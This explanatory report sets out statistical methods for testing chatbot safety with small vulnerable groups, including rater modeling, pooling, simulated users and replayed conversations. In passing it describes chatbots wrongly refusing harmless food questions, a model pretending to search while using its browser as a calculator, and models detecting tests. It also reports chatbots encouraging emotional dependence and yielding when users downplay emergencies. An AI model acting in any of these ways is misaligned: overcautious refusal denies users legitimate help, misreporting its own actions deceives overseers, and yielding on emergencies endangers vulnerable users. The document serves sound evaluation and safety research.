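*Forest vs Tree* treated ratings of different items as independent, although a strict rater tends to be strict about all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, checked how much this assumption matters with a bootstrap, which builds new datasets by randomly sampling an existing one with replacement. In one version, they drew a set of raters and kept each person's ratings of all the items together. In another, they drew new raters for every item, which discards the link between one person's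 ratings. They simulated two models, one that followed the human ratings and one with 30% of its responses altered at random, and tested whether the difference between them was significant.

Keeping each rater's judgements together raised the p-values. On DICES, with 5,000 ratings and accuracy against the majority vote as the measure, the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045. The effect was larger on the toxicity dataset, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments. Keeping those batches intact raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result on accuracy from 500 to 2,500. When Pandita and colleagues altered only 20% of the responses, the accuracy result on DICES needed 25,000 ratings to be significant if they ignored who gave each rating, and was still not significant at 50,000 if they took this into account.

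They conclude that collecting more responses per item is often an efficient way to spend the budget. On DICES, measures that compare the full spread of opinion needed as few as 1,000 ratings in total, with 100 raters per conversation, while measures based on the majority vote needed at least 2,500. But 1,000 ratings at 100 per conversation cover only ten conversations, far too few to find failures that depend on the topic. On the toxicity data, one rating per comment was best for accuracy. That dataset has only about five real raters per comment, so a simulated panel of 20 repeats the same few opinions and can't show what 20 different people would add.

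Pandita and colleagues leave demographic subgroups to future work, but their main result should still apply to the example company's graders. If one lenient clinician reads all 290 transcripts, her leniency affects every rating, and having her read another hundred won't average it out.

### Four raters for a language

In practice, group panels are often far smaller than any of these studies recommend. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, July 2026) is a safety benchmark covering six Asia-Pacific countries and eight languages. It pairs short questions with pictures, each harmless alone but troublesome together, such as "Should I gift this?" with a photo of a clock. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds almost the same as "attending a funeral". Only three local raters judged each answer in a sample for safety and cultural appropriateness.

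India had 12 raters, four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English, with two women and two men in each group. All eight Tamil and Hindi raters were Hindu. The English group had two Muslims, a Hindu and a Catholic. Pakistan and Bangladesh had three volunteers each, and the Bangladesh team collected no demographic data, partly because the data could have identified people in such a small group.

Four raters can explain that a gift is taboo, correct a translation, or point out that an answer recommends something illegal, because each of these takes only one person who knows. But they can't show how many speakers of the language would share their view. Even if the four were a random sample and all found an answer acceptable, the 95% confidence interval for the share of speakers who would agree would run from 40% to 100%. A random group of four also has a 66% chance of including no one from a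 minority that makes up 10% of speakers. Rating thousands of answers doesn't fix this, because the same four people rate them all.

No Muslim or Christian judged the Hindi or Tamil answers. This gap matters because religious insensitivity was a more prominent issue in the Indian prompts than in those from other countries. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that such labels reflect the biases of the people who supplied them, and that the Singapore panels left out the Chinese population.

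High agreement among a few raters is weak evidence that they represent the wider group. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was at least 0.91 in Bangladesh and Singapore but only 0.35 to 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. Raters in Bangladesh may have agreed because the norms there are clearer, or simply because three volunteers who trained together were alike.

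Pluralis also saved money by collecting one answer per prompt from each model, and used the savings to cover a wider range of prompts. In a pilot with three answers per prompt, the safety verdicts agreed 80% to 97% of the time, depending on the country and language, and the verdicts on appropriateness 72% to 83%. Collecting one answer per prompt is sensible for estimating an average but riskier for finding rare failures, since a prompt that produces a harmful answer one time in ten will look safe in 90% of single tries.

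### Splitting a budget when the group is small

The company should start by deciding how many sessions to ask of each person. For a fixed budget, the most precise estimate of the failure rate comes from

sessions per person = √( (cost of finding a person / cost of a session) × (1 − ρ) / ρ )

Finding one person with an eating disorder costs 50 units of screening and a session costs 20, so at a correlation of 0.5 the best number of sessions per person is 1.6. For a group that makes up 0.15% of users, finding one person costs 667 units and the best number is 5.8 sessions. At a correlation of 0.1, both session numbers would be three times as high. The table shows what the company gets at a correlation of 0.5 for the price of 29 people doing one session each.

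| Sessions per person | People, 2% group | Effective sessions, 2% group | People, 0.15% group | Effective sessions, 0.15% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 2 | 22 | 29 | 28 | 37 |
| 5 | 13 | 22 | 25 | 42 |
| 10 | 8 | 15 | 22 | 40 |

Ten sessions per tester would halve the panel's value for the 2% group but increase it by more than a third for the rarer group. Health surveyors face the same trade-off when travel is expensive. A table in *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* includes two designs that keep the risks of error within the same 10% limits when the correlation is only 0.01. Taking 26 samples from two clusters costs $1,260, while taking 20 samples from 20 clusters costs $10,200.

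The main limit is often how many people will take part, however much they are paid. Suppose the company can find only 12 testers, and that 18% of the group are vulnerable to the failure and meet it in 55% of their sessions, while the rest never do. The average rate is then 10% and the within-person correlation is 0.5. The 12 testers have a 72% chance of revealing the failure with one session each, 85% with two and 89% with three. More sessions cannot raise this chance above 91%, because there is a 9% chance that none of the 12 is vulnerable.

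It is therefore reasonable to give each tester three sessions, one on a task that everyone does and two on tasks that differ from tester to tester. The shared task helps to show whether failures depend on the tester. This plan covers up to 25 tasks, compared with three if everyone did the same ones.

Whether a calorie target endangers someone with anorexia is a clinical question, so a few clinicians who know each tester's circumstances can grade the 36 transcripts for danger. If six clinicians each read one transcript from every tester, each transcript gets two readings, and a strict or lenient clinician affects all the testers equally. People in the group may disagree about whether an answer feels shaming, so the company should ask all 12 testers to rate the same small set of answers. Even then, if six of the 12 found an answer shaming, the true share in the group could be anywhere from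 21% to 79%.

If there is money left, the company should keep looking for more testers, because a thirteenth tester who does three sessions raises the chance of detection slightly more than a fourth session from each of the other 12.

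## Estimating failure rates for groups with only a handful of testers

If the example company can find only 12 testers with an eating disorder, it will learn very little about the group's failure rate. If three of the 12 encounter a failure, the observed rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 57%. Even if none of them do, the interval runs from 0% to about 26%.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) observes that evaluators tend to leave small groups out of the results or merge them into a category like "other". Groups become small quickly when people are divided by several characteristics. The paper's test set of 5,000 diabetes patients included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, but only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Dividing the patients by race, sex and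 age gave 32 groups, nearly half of them with fewer than 25 people.

Merging small groups can hide a high failure rate in one of them. If the company combined its 12 testers, three of whom met the failure, with 88 people from other small groups, two of whom also met it, the category's rate would be 5%. A reader who saw only that figure couldn't tell that three of the five failures came from the group of 12.

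### New York's 2% exclusion

New York City law provides for leaving small groups out of bias audits. Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects from each group, then divides each share by the highest one to get that group's impact ratio. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, although the New York law sets no minimum.

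*§ 5-301 Bias Audit* of the Rules of the City of New York lets the auditor leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still include a justification for the exclusion and the category's number of applicants and selection rate. Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, trace the exclusion to the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

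The city's own worked example illustrates the risk. It has 2,571 applicants in 14 combinations of sex and ethnicity, and only Native American women have an impact ratio below 0.8. Their ratio is 0.789, but the auditor could leave them out because there are only 17 of them. The ratio is also very unreliable. The tool selected seven of the 17, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

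A minimum number of people would be a better way than a percentage to decide which groups are too small, because precision depends mostly on the count. In the 2,571-person example, auditors can exclude a group of 51 people. In a second example in the same rule, with 168 applicants, they must include four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, who make up 2.4% of the total. Three of the four score above the median, so the group ties for the highest rate, which the auditor uses as the benchmark for every other group.

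Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits published under the law in *Auditing the Audits*. The exclusion often left Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants without an impact ratio. 83% of the audits were also missing the race or sex of some applicants. For groups this small, a few applicants of unknown race could move the ratio to almost any value.

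The exclusion was still in the city's rules in November 2025, but enforcement has been weak. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement actions by mid-2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" that December. Enforcement may be getting stronger. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the responsible agency has more staff and a more aggressive commissioner, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

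### How partial pooling works

Partial pooling keeps a small group in the results but pulls its estimate toward the average of the other groups. The fewer testers the group has, the harder the pull:

pooled estimate = overall rate + w × (observed rate − overall rate)

The weight *w* is

w = between-group variance / (between-group variance + sampling variance)

Between-group variance measures how much the groups' true rates differ. Sampling variance measures how far a group's observed rate is likely to be from its true rate by chance. When a group has thousands of testers, its sampling variance is close to zero, so *w* is close to 1 and the estimate is close to the group's observed rate. When a group has very few testers, *w* is close to 0 and the estimate is close to the overall rate.

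The method requires a failure that testers in every group could encounter, such as the chatbot wrongly refusing to answer harmless questions about food. Suppose the chatbot wrongly refuses three of the 12 testers with an eating disorder, the overall refusal rate is 2%, and the groups' true rates have a standard deviation of three percentage points.

The between-group variance is 0.03², or 0.0009. The sampling variance, calculated from the group's own results, is 0.25 × 0.75 / 12, or 0.0156. The weight is therefore 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.0156), or 0.0545. The observed rate is 23 points above the overall rate. Multiplying that difference by the weight leaves only 1.25 points, so the group's pooled estimate is about 3.3%.

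Pooling reduces errors on average, even though turning 25% into 3.3% looks wrong. If the groups' true rates vary by three points around 2%, a raw rate from 12 testers will typically miss the true rate by about four points. Guessing 2% for every group will typically miss by three points, and partial pooling with a good estimate of the sampling variance will typically miss by about 2.4.

### The group that differs from the rest

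A safety test is meant to find groups that differ from the others, but partial pooling treats such a group's result as a fluke. With an average of 2% and a spread of three points, a true rate of 25% would be almost eight standard deviations above the average. That is practically impossible under the model, so the three refusals are treated as bad luck. Yet if the group's true rate were the pooled estimate of 3.3%, the chatbot would refuse three or more of 12 testers less than 1% of the time. A company that published only the pooled figure would hide the result it recruited these testers to find.

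Part of the drop comes from a flaw in the calculation. The sampling variance depends on the group's own observed rate, so a high failure rate raises the variance and lowers the weight on that rate. If the chatbot refused six of the 12 testers, the pooled estimate would still be only 4.0%. If it refused none, the sampling variance would be zero, and the formula would return 0% with no pooling.

Herlihy and colleagues avoid this by estimating one variance from all the groups and dividing it by each group's size. In the example, the overall rate gives a sampling variance of 0.02 × 0.98 / 12, or 0.0016. The weight rises to 0.36, which raises the pooled estimate to 10.2%. The table compares the two methods for groups with an observed rate of 25%.

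| Testers | Refusals | Estimate with the group's own variance | Estimate with a shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3.3% | 10.2% |
| 40 | 10 | 5.7% | 16.9% |
| 100 | 25 | 9.5% | 20.9% |
| 400 | 100 | 17.1% | 23.8% |

The shared variance is clearly better for rare failures, but it doesn't answer the objection, because if the true rate is 25%, an estimate of 10.2% is still less than half that. Pooling is also unsuitable for the harmful diet advice, whatever variance is used, because every other group has a rate of zero for that failure and pooling would pull the estimate toward zero.

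### Structured regression

One way to address the objection is to base a small group's estimate partly on data from similar groups instead of from everybody. In 2021, Miller and colleagues used a method of this kind to evaluate AI models that produce scores, such as a patient's risk. Herlihy and colleagues developed a version that also works for systems without scores, such as speech recognition, and that gave more accurate estimates in their tests. Their structured regression predicts each group's result from its separate attributes (such as being female or over 80), other facts that might explain the result (such as how often its members had been in hospital), and an indicator for that exact combination of attributes. An estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can then draw on data from other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80.

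A penalty on large coefficients controls how much the model borrows across groups. With no penalty, each group keeps its raw result, and a very large penalty gives every group the same average. Herlihy and colleagues chose the penalty by repeatedly fitting the model to nine-tenths of the data and checking its predictions on the remaining tenth.

The method was tested on a model that predicts which diabetes patients will soon return to hospital. About 74,000 admissions supplied the true rates, and the evaluation used repeated samples of 5,000. Structured regression was much more accurate than raw rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Two simpler kinds of partial pooling did about as well. Structured regression's main advantages were its ability to use extra information and its reliable confidence intervals, up to 20% narrower than the standard ones.

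The method works best for intersections of groups, because each intersection shares attributes with larger groups. It would help the company estimate the refusal rate for men over 60 with an eating disorder, but it would help much less with the rate for everyone with an eating disorder, since no larger group shares that attribute.

Structured regression also still pulls extreme estimates toward the average. Herlihy and colleagues applied it to speech recognition systems from five companies, which made the most errors for Black men and the fewest for white women. The method did this to the error rates it estimated for both groups, and the effect was larger when it treated each of the 105 speakers as one observation instead of counting all 4,282 recordings separately.

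### Checking the fit and showing the counts

A company can also check whether a group belongs in the pool. Under a common model for varying rates, if refusal rates across groups average 2% with a spread of three percentage points, three or more refusals among a group's 12 testers would occur only about 1% of the time. That is a good reason to doubt that the eating-disorder group resembles the rest, but a weaker one if the company checked 20 groups and picked out the worst.

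Herlihy and colleagues use goodness-of-fit tests to check whether a more detailed model explains significantly more than a simple one. For example, comparing a model that includes only race and sex with one that also includes their combination would show whether Black women fare worse than the two attributes alone would predict.

The tests produce both false positives and false negatives. In the speech data, they found a significant combined effect of race and sex when every recording counted as independent, but not when each speaker counted once. Herlihy and colleagues also created artificial data with known answers. The test found an age-and-race interaction where they had planted one, but it also found one where only the patients' number of diagnoses mattered. For one important measure, how often the hospital model missed patients who would return, the tests found no differences between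 groups. Herlihy and colleagues concluded that the samples were too small to tell whether the model served all groups equally.

The most dependable safeguard is for the company to print the raw count beside the pooled estimate, as in "3 of 12 refused, 25% observed, 10% after pooling". A reader can then see the high observed rate and how little data it comes from.

### Intervals for very small groups

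*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a free software toolbox designed mainly for medical imaging, leaves each group's estimate unadjusted and focuses on showing its uncertainty properly. For simple rates it uses the Wilson interval, which works well in small samples. If the chatbot refused none of the 12 testers, the usual textbook interval would run from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 24%. If it refused three, the Wilson interval would run from 9% to 53%.

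Medical models often give each patient a risk score, and researchers judge these models by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a healthy one. The standard confidence interval for the AUC is very unreliable in small groups, so meval uses Newcombe's method instead for groups of 50 or fewer. It also corrects for the number of groups tested.

The toolbox still lets users exclude groups below a minimum size. A minimum of 20 would exclude the 12 testers. The comparisons can also mislead, because meval tests young women against older men, who differ from them on both attributes. A gap could then come from age, sex or the combination, and the test can't separate these explanations.

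Another way to borrow information is to generate artificial members of small groups. Van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, did this with a generative model trained on real test data, and got more accurate estimates than they did from the real data alone. But the generator fills gaps with patterns from the whole dataset, so, like pooling, it will miss what is exceptional about a group if nothing in the data suggests it.

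### Separating danger from detectability

A group can be in serious danger and still be too small to produce a statistically significant result. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) proposes ranking groups with an index that leaves out statistical power. The index combines a group's death rate with the gap between two medical models' AUCs for that group, which measures how badly the models disagree. Disagreement between models is not the same as a failure that a user experiences, but ranking small groups poses a similar problem in both cases.

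In one simulation, Adu Bonsu compared a small group that had a severe problem with a large group that had a trivial one. The index ranked the small group first in every run, while a version that also rewarded statistical power did so in 94% of runs. In another simulation, with a single planted failure, the index ranked the affected group first in 75% of runs, while a ranking by disagreement alone did so in 11%. Severity therefore affected the ranking much more than leaving out power did.

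Two further simulations show why results from small groups still need caution. With 25 patients and no real disagreement between the models, the procedure reported a disagreement 61% of the time. With ten patients, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 91% of the time. The intervals became reliable only at around 100 patients.

Adu Bonsu also applied the index to intensive care records, dividing the patients into 158 groups. Heart patients aged 80 and over had the highest score, 0.31, above the priority threshold of 0.25. The index measured danger separately from detectability, but the final decision rule also required statistical evidence, and the 581 patients in this group were too few for adequate power. No group qualified as high priority. The ranking was also unstable, since it had almost no correlation (0.03) with the size of the disagreements in a separate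 part of the data.

### When to pool, recruit more or act

The table shows what the company would know after testing 12 people for wrongful refusals. The pooled estimates use the shared variance.

| Refusals among 12 testers | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 26% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 8% | 0.2% to 38% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 25% | 5% to 57% | 10.2% |

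Pooling makes sense when the failure is mild and could affect any user, and the company needs rough estimates for many groups, for instance to decide which groups to recruit more testers from. It should never be the reason for declaring a group safe. The 1.3% in the top row is low mainly because the chatbot rarely refuses people outside the group, and the results from the group's own testers don't rule out a rate of 20%.

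Recruiting more testers is the best response when the raw and pooled figures would lead to different decisions. After one refusal, the company could recruit the remaining 17 people in its planned panel of 29. If the true rate is 10%, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the 17 will also be refused. A second refusal would show that the rate is above a 1% ceiling.

Three refusals among 12 testers are already strong evidence that the true rate is above 1%. If it were 1%, a result at least that bad would happen about once in 5,000 panels. The company should start looking for the cause immediately, and recruit more testers only if it needs to know how common the problem is or whether a fix has worked.

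For severe harms, one confirmed case is enough to act. The company doesn't need to know the failure rate to know that the chatbot can give dangerous advice, though the rate affects how many people are at risk. It should rerun the conversation several times and look for the same advice in similar ones. For a high-priority group, Adu Bonsu suggests collecting more data, using pooled estimates for the time being, or restricting the model's use until further tests are complete. Only the last protects users in the meantime. The company could, for example, stop the chatbot from writing diet plans until it has fixed the failure and tested the new version with people who have an eating disorder.

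## Simulated users, experts and replayed conversations in place of group members

A developer can't ethically ask people in a suicidal crisis to test a chatbot that might encourage suicide, and the example company has already ruled out testers who are acutely ill with an eating disorder. Other groups are so rare that recruiting them is too expensive. For example, finding 29 members of a group that makes up 0.07% of users takes more than 41,000 screening questions. In these cases, developers rely on language models that play members of the group, experts who know the group, or past conversations in which members took part.

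### How a simulated user works

In a simulated test, one AI model usually plays the user, the chatbot under test replies, and a third model, the judge, scores the transcript. The developer writes a profile telling the first model who the user is, what they want and how they write. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) includes a profile of a Kenyan woman with high blood sugar who can't afford the brown rice and oats that a health chatbot keeps recommending. The profile describes her budget, her mix of Swahili and English, her short messages and her limited patience with advice she can't follow.

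Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues built SIM-VAIL, a grid of such profiles, in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026). Each profile pairs one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan. Each of the 30 profiles talked to each chatbot three times, which gave 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges across nine chatbots. A judge model scored each conversation from 1 (nothing concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful).

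The chatbots gave the most concerning replies to simulated users with psychosis or mania, and the least concerning to those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average of 1.0, followed by GPT-5 with 3.0. Simulated healthy adults with the same six aims got significantly safer replies, so a panel without vulnerable users would have made the chatbots look safer than they were. Replies also grew more concerning as conversations went on, which a test with one question and one answer can't detect.

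Simulation allows experiments that nobody could run on a person in crisis. Weilnhammer and colleagues took conversations up to the first reply that scored 7 or more, replaced that reply with a safer one, and let both versions continue. The chatbot's replies stayed safer in the edited version for the five further exchanges they tested.

The scores do not measure how often real patients get harmful replies, because the simulated users had instructions to provoke failures and a conversation could end as soon as one of them succeeded. Users who try to cause failures could produce more of them than ordinary patients would, so the results may not be a lower bound on the risk, as Weilnhammer and colleagues claim they are. Three runs per profile are also too few to show that a chatbot is safe, since they have only a 27% chance of revealing a failure that happens in 10% of conversations.

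### Simulated teenagers

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots on 32,555 conversations with simulated users aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, which branched into 983 versions. For example, the teenager agrees to tell a parent in one version and refuses in another. The conversation is identical up to that point, so any later difference comes from the teenager's reply or from chance. A judge model then applied up to 22 safety criteria to each conversation.

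Mock and colleagues ran every chatbot with and without a prompt saying that the user was a teenager and asking for extra care.

| Failure | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Not responding properly to self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

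The prompt mostly reduced behaviour that it explicitly discouraged. It couldn't make a chatbot pick up on a hint, perhaps because chatbots can mention a warning sign in their reasoning without treating it as a risk. Among the chatbots whose reasoning was saved, this happened for 30% of the opening messages that contained a warning sign. The improvement also depends on the chatbot knowing the user's age, which a real product may have to guess.

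These percentages are higher than the failure rate of a typical conversation, because a chatbot was counted as failing a criterion if it failed in any version of the scenario. If the roughly nine versions of each scenario were independent, a 6% failure rate in each would produce 43%. They aren't independent, so the rate per conversation is probably higher. When Mock and colleagues counted versions separately, to compare teenagers who accepted help with those who declined it, the failure rates without the prompt were 20% and 24%.

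The matched versions are more useful than the totals. Without the prompt, failures on mental health diagnosis and on substance misuse each rose by about 12 percentage points when teenagers pushed back against a refusal. A human panel could hardly measure this, because no two teenagers would have the same conversation before the refusal.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Language models are too polite to make convincing users. In early versions of *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, the simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers had to tell the simulated users to end the conversation if it was no longer helping.

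Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. The simulators gave all their information at once and seldom seemed unsure. When the chatbot made a mistake, they changed course without objecting. The chatbot therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 on an index of similarity to real users, while separate groups of people scored about 93 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. Combining simulators with different weaknesses narrowed it somewhat.

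The gap between simulated and real users is wider for some groups than for others. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people in four countries tried to get a shopping chatbot to complete 18 tasks, chosen so that simulated users succeeded half the time on average. American speakers of standard English succeeded 51% of the time, but speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect used by many Black Americans, succeeded 39% of the time. A developer who had only the simulator's results would not have seen this difference.

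Averages also hid errors on individual tasks. At a given level of difficulty, the simulated success rate was off by about 12 percentage points for speakers of standard English and 20 for speakers of the dialect. Seshadri and colleagues used a generic simulated user. A profile written for speakers of the dialect might be more accurate, but it might also rely on stereotypes.

Developers can reduce these problems by basing profiles on real conversations. Mittal and colleagues did this for three WhatsApp health chatbots, which covered hearing in South Africa, diabetes in Kenya and breathing problems in India. Local staff compared the simulated users with past users and asked for changes until they found them representative. Conversations with the simulated users then showed that the chatbots recognised emergencies but backed down when the user played down the symptoms. One chatbot told a woman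 who was 32 weeks pregnant, and whose baby was moving less than usual, that feeling a few movements "can be normal".

In Kenya, the chatbot initially maintained its warning in only two of nine such scenarios, but it did so in all nine after changes to its instructions and software.

The local staff checked how the simulated users wrote and behaved, but those checks can't show whether real users encounter this failure as often. Simulations can also have their own faults. In the first three Kenyan rounds, the chatbot retained information from earlier scenarios and addressed a farmer as a new mother. Mittal and colleagues say developers still need to monitor the chatbot after release, because real users and conversations are more varied than any set of profiles.

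### Why a thousand runs don't correct a bad profile

Running a profile again costs very little, so it is tempting to run it a thousand times. This reduces the noise from chance but does nothing about errors in the profile. For a failure rate estimated from *n* independent runs,

expected squared error = (simulated rate − true rate)² + simulated rate × (1 − simulated rate) / n

Only the last term shrinks as *n* grows. Suppose real members of the example company's group get harmful diet advice in 10% of sessions. The simulated user gets it in only 1%, because it says in its first message that it is recovering from anorexia, which makes the chatbot more careful. The typical error is about 9.2 percentage points with 29 runs and 9.0 with 1,000. But the larger test looks far more convincing, because ten failures in 1,000 runs give a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 1.8%.

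Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give a similar example for surveys, in which the true average is 0.4 and the model's is 0.6. With six simulated answers or fewer, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful, and from about 18 it is so narrow that it excludes the true average. To choose the number of simulated answers, they take questions that people have already answered and find the largest number at which the intervals still usually contain the human result. They use that number to estimate how many real respondents the model is worth. GPT-4o was worth about 58 on opinion questions, while every model they tested was worth about 20 or fewer on school mathematics.

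If a simulator for chatbot tests gave as much information as 20 real people, a test that found no failures would leave an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate, however many conversations the developer ran. No one has established how many real people a simulator can stand in for when the group is people with an eating disorder, and doing so would require results from real members of the group. The method therefore works best where the developer could have recruited some members anyway.

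Writing more profiles helps more than repeating the same ones. When Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated a conversation with the same profile and chatbot, the scores had a correlation of 0.75. By the design effect for repeated sessions, 1,000 runs of one profile would give about as much information about the average over all profiles as 1.3 independent conversations. Thirty profiles with three runs each would equal 36 independent conversations, and with 1,000 runs each, only 40. The correlation for a single chatbot may be lower, since the 0.75 partly reflects differences between chatbots.

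Adding more simulated user profiles can't remove a mistake that they all share, such as excessive politeness. The profiles also have to differ in ways that matter. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, ran 960 conversations about suicide on eight versions of publicly available chatbots. Companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general chatbots. The choice of profiles probably doesn't explain a gap that large. But all 960 conversations came from six invented people, each at two stages of a crisis, so they are weak evidence about suicidal users who differ from those six.

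### What clinicians can and can't replace

Clinicians have seen many more members of a group than a small panel would contain. They can describe situations that a developer wouldn't think of and say what a safe answer must include. The twelve clinicians who worked on SAFE-Teen based scenarios on cases or common patterns from their practice, had a colleague check each one, and revised the safety criteria over 11 rounds. They also specified what the simulated teenager would reveal only if asked, which is essential for testing whether a chatbot asks.

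Clinicians grading answers can recognise danger in one that looks harmless, provided they know the user's circumstances. But a single clinician's rating is a weak standard. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 doctors rate 375 exchanges from their simulations, and the reliability of a single rating was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reaching 0.8 would require averaging ratings from about nine doctors. The judge model agreed with individual doctors slightly better than they agreed with each other, which suggests that it is a reasonable substitute for one doctor but doesn't show that either is right.

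High agreement with experts can also overstate how reliable a judge model is. In Mock and colleagues' check of 30 conversations, the judge model matched the clinicians' majority 91% of the time, but most of those judgements were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 judgements about whether a relevant reply was good enough, the agreement score was 0.66. Liao and colleagues asked six experts to approve the definitions in their scoring rules, which shows that the definitions are sensible but not that the judge model applied them correctly.

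Experts can't stand in for group members in testing how members behave or how an answer affects them. Doctors rated 80% of Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated messages plausible or genuine, but they mostly know how patients talk to doctors. Clinicians also see mainly people who seek treatment, so they may know least about members who rely on a chatbot instead. No teenagers checked the messages in SAFE-Teen.

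### Replaying past conversations

A developer with an older chatbot already has messages from real members of small groups, written without any thought of a test. *Deployment simulation* replays such conversations with a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations, keep everything up to each message, and delete the rest.
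2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an automated audit to search the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Add any that matter to the list of known misbehaviours, and have a grader model estimate how often each one occurs.
5. Measure the same rates after release and compare them with the forecasts.

No user sees the new replies in a replayed conversation, so a dangerous one can't hurt anybody. Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of those from conventional tests.

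Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half between models, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, got seven of 13 right (54%). With only 13 cases, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (64% to 100% for the forecasts and 25% to 81% for the older test). Across all 27 changes, including small ones, the forecasts got 20 right and the older test got 16.

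Forecasting the rates was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming the rates would not change. The table shows the three categories closest to mental health and the least accurate forecast, as rates per 100,000 replies.

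| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In all four rows, the previous model's rate was a better predictor than the forecast. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the real product, which they expect to fix. The emotional reliance forecast is more worrying for small groups, because it predicted a slight fall but the rate rose to two and a half times its previous level.

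The replay also tests only one reply from the new model. The earlier turns come from a conversation with the old model, so the replay can't show whether the new model would slowly make a user dependent. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more exchanges, but their test was preliminary and measured overall rates, not harm to particular users.

### When the group sends one message in 10,000

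The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour should detect any that occur in at least about 0.003% of replies. Williams and colleagues assume that it will find anything that appears at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 replies. A misbehaviour that occurs in 0.003% of replies would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of that size, and almost certainly at least ten times.

A failure confined to a small group can easily be rarer than that. Suppose 0.01% of messages come from the group, which was OpenAI's estimate for messages with signs of psychosis or mania, and the model answers 10% of them badly. Bad replies then make up 0.01% × 10% = 0.001% of all replies, or seven in 700,000. The chance of getting ten or more is only 17%. The model would have to fail on about 29% of the group's messages to reach the threshold.

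If the developer already knows about the failure and has a grader for it, the limit is lower, at about one in 200,000 messages (0.0005%) according to OpenAI. Seven cases would then be enough for a rough estimate, but a grader that wrongly flagged one reply in 100,000 would double the count.

The seven bad replies are much easier to see among the group's own messages. A random sample of 700,000 messages contains about 70 from the group. Seven failures out of 70 is a rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 20% if the messages come from different people. The developer only has to identify those 70 messages, remove false alarms and report on the group separately.

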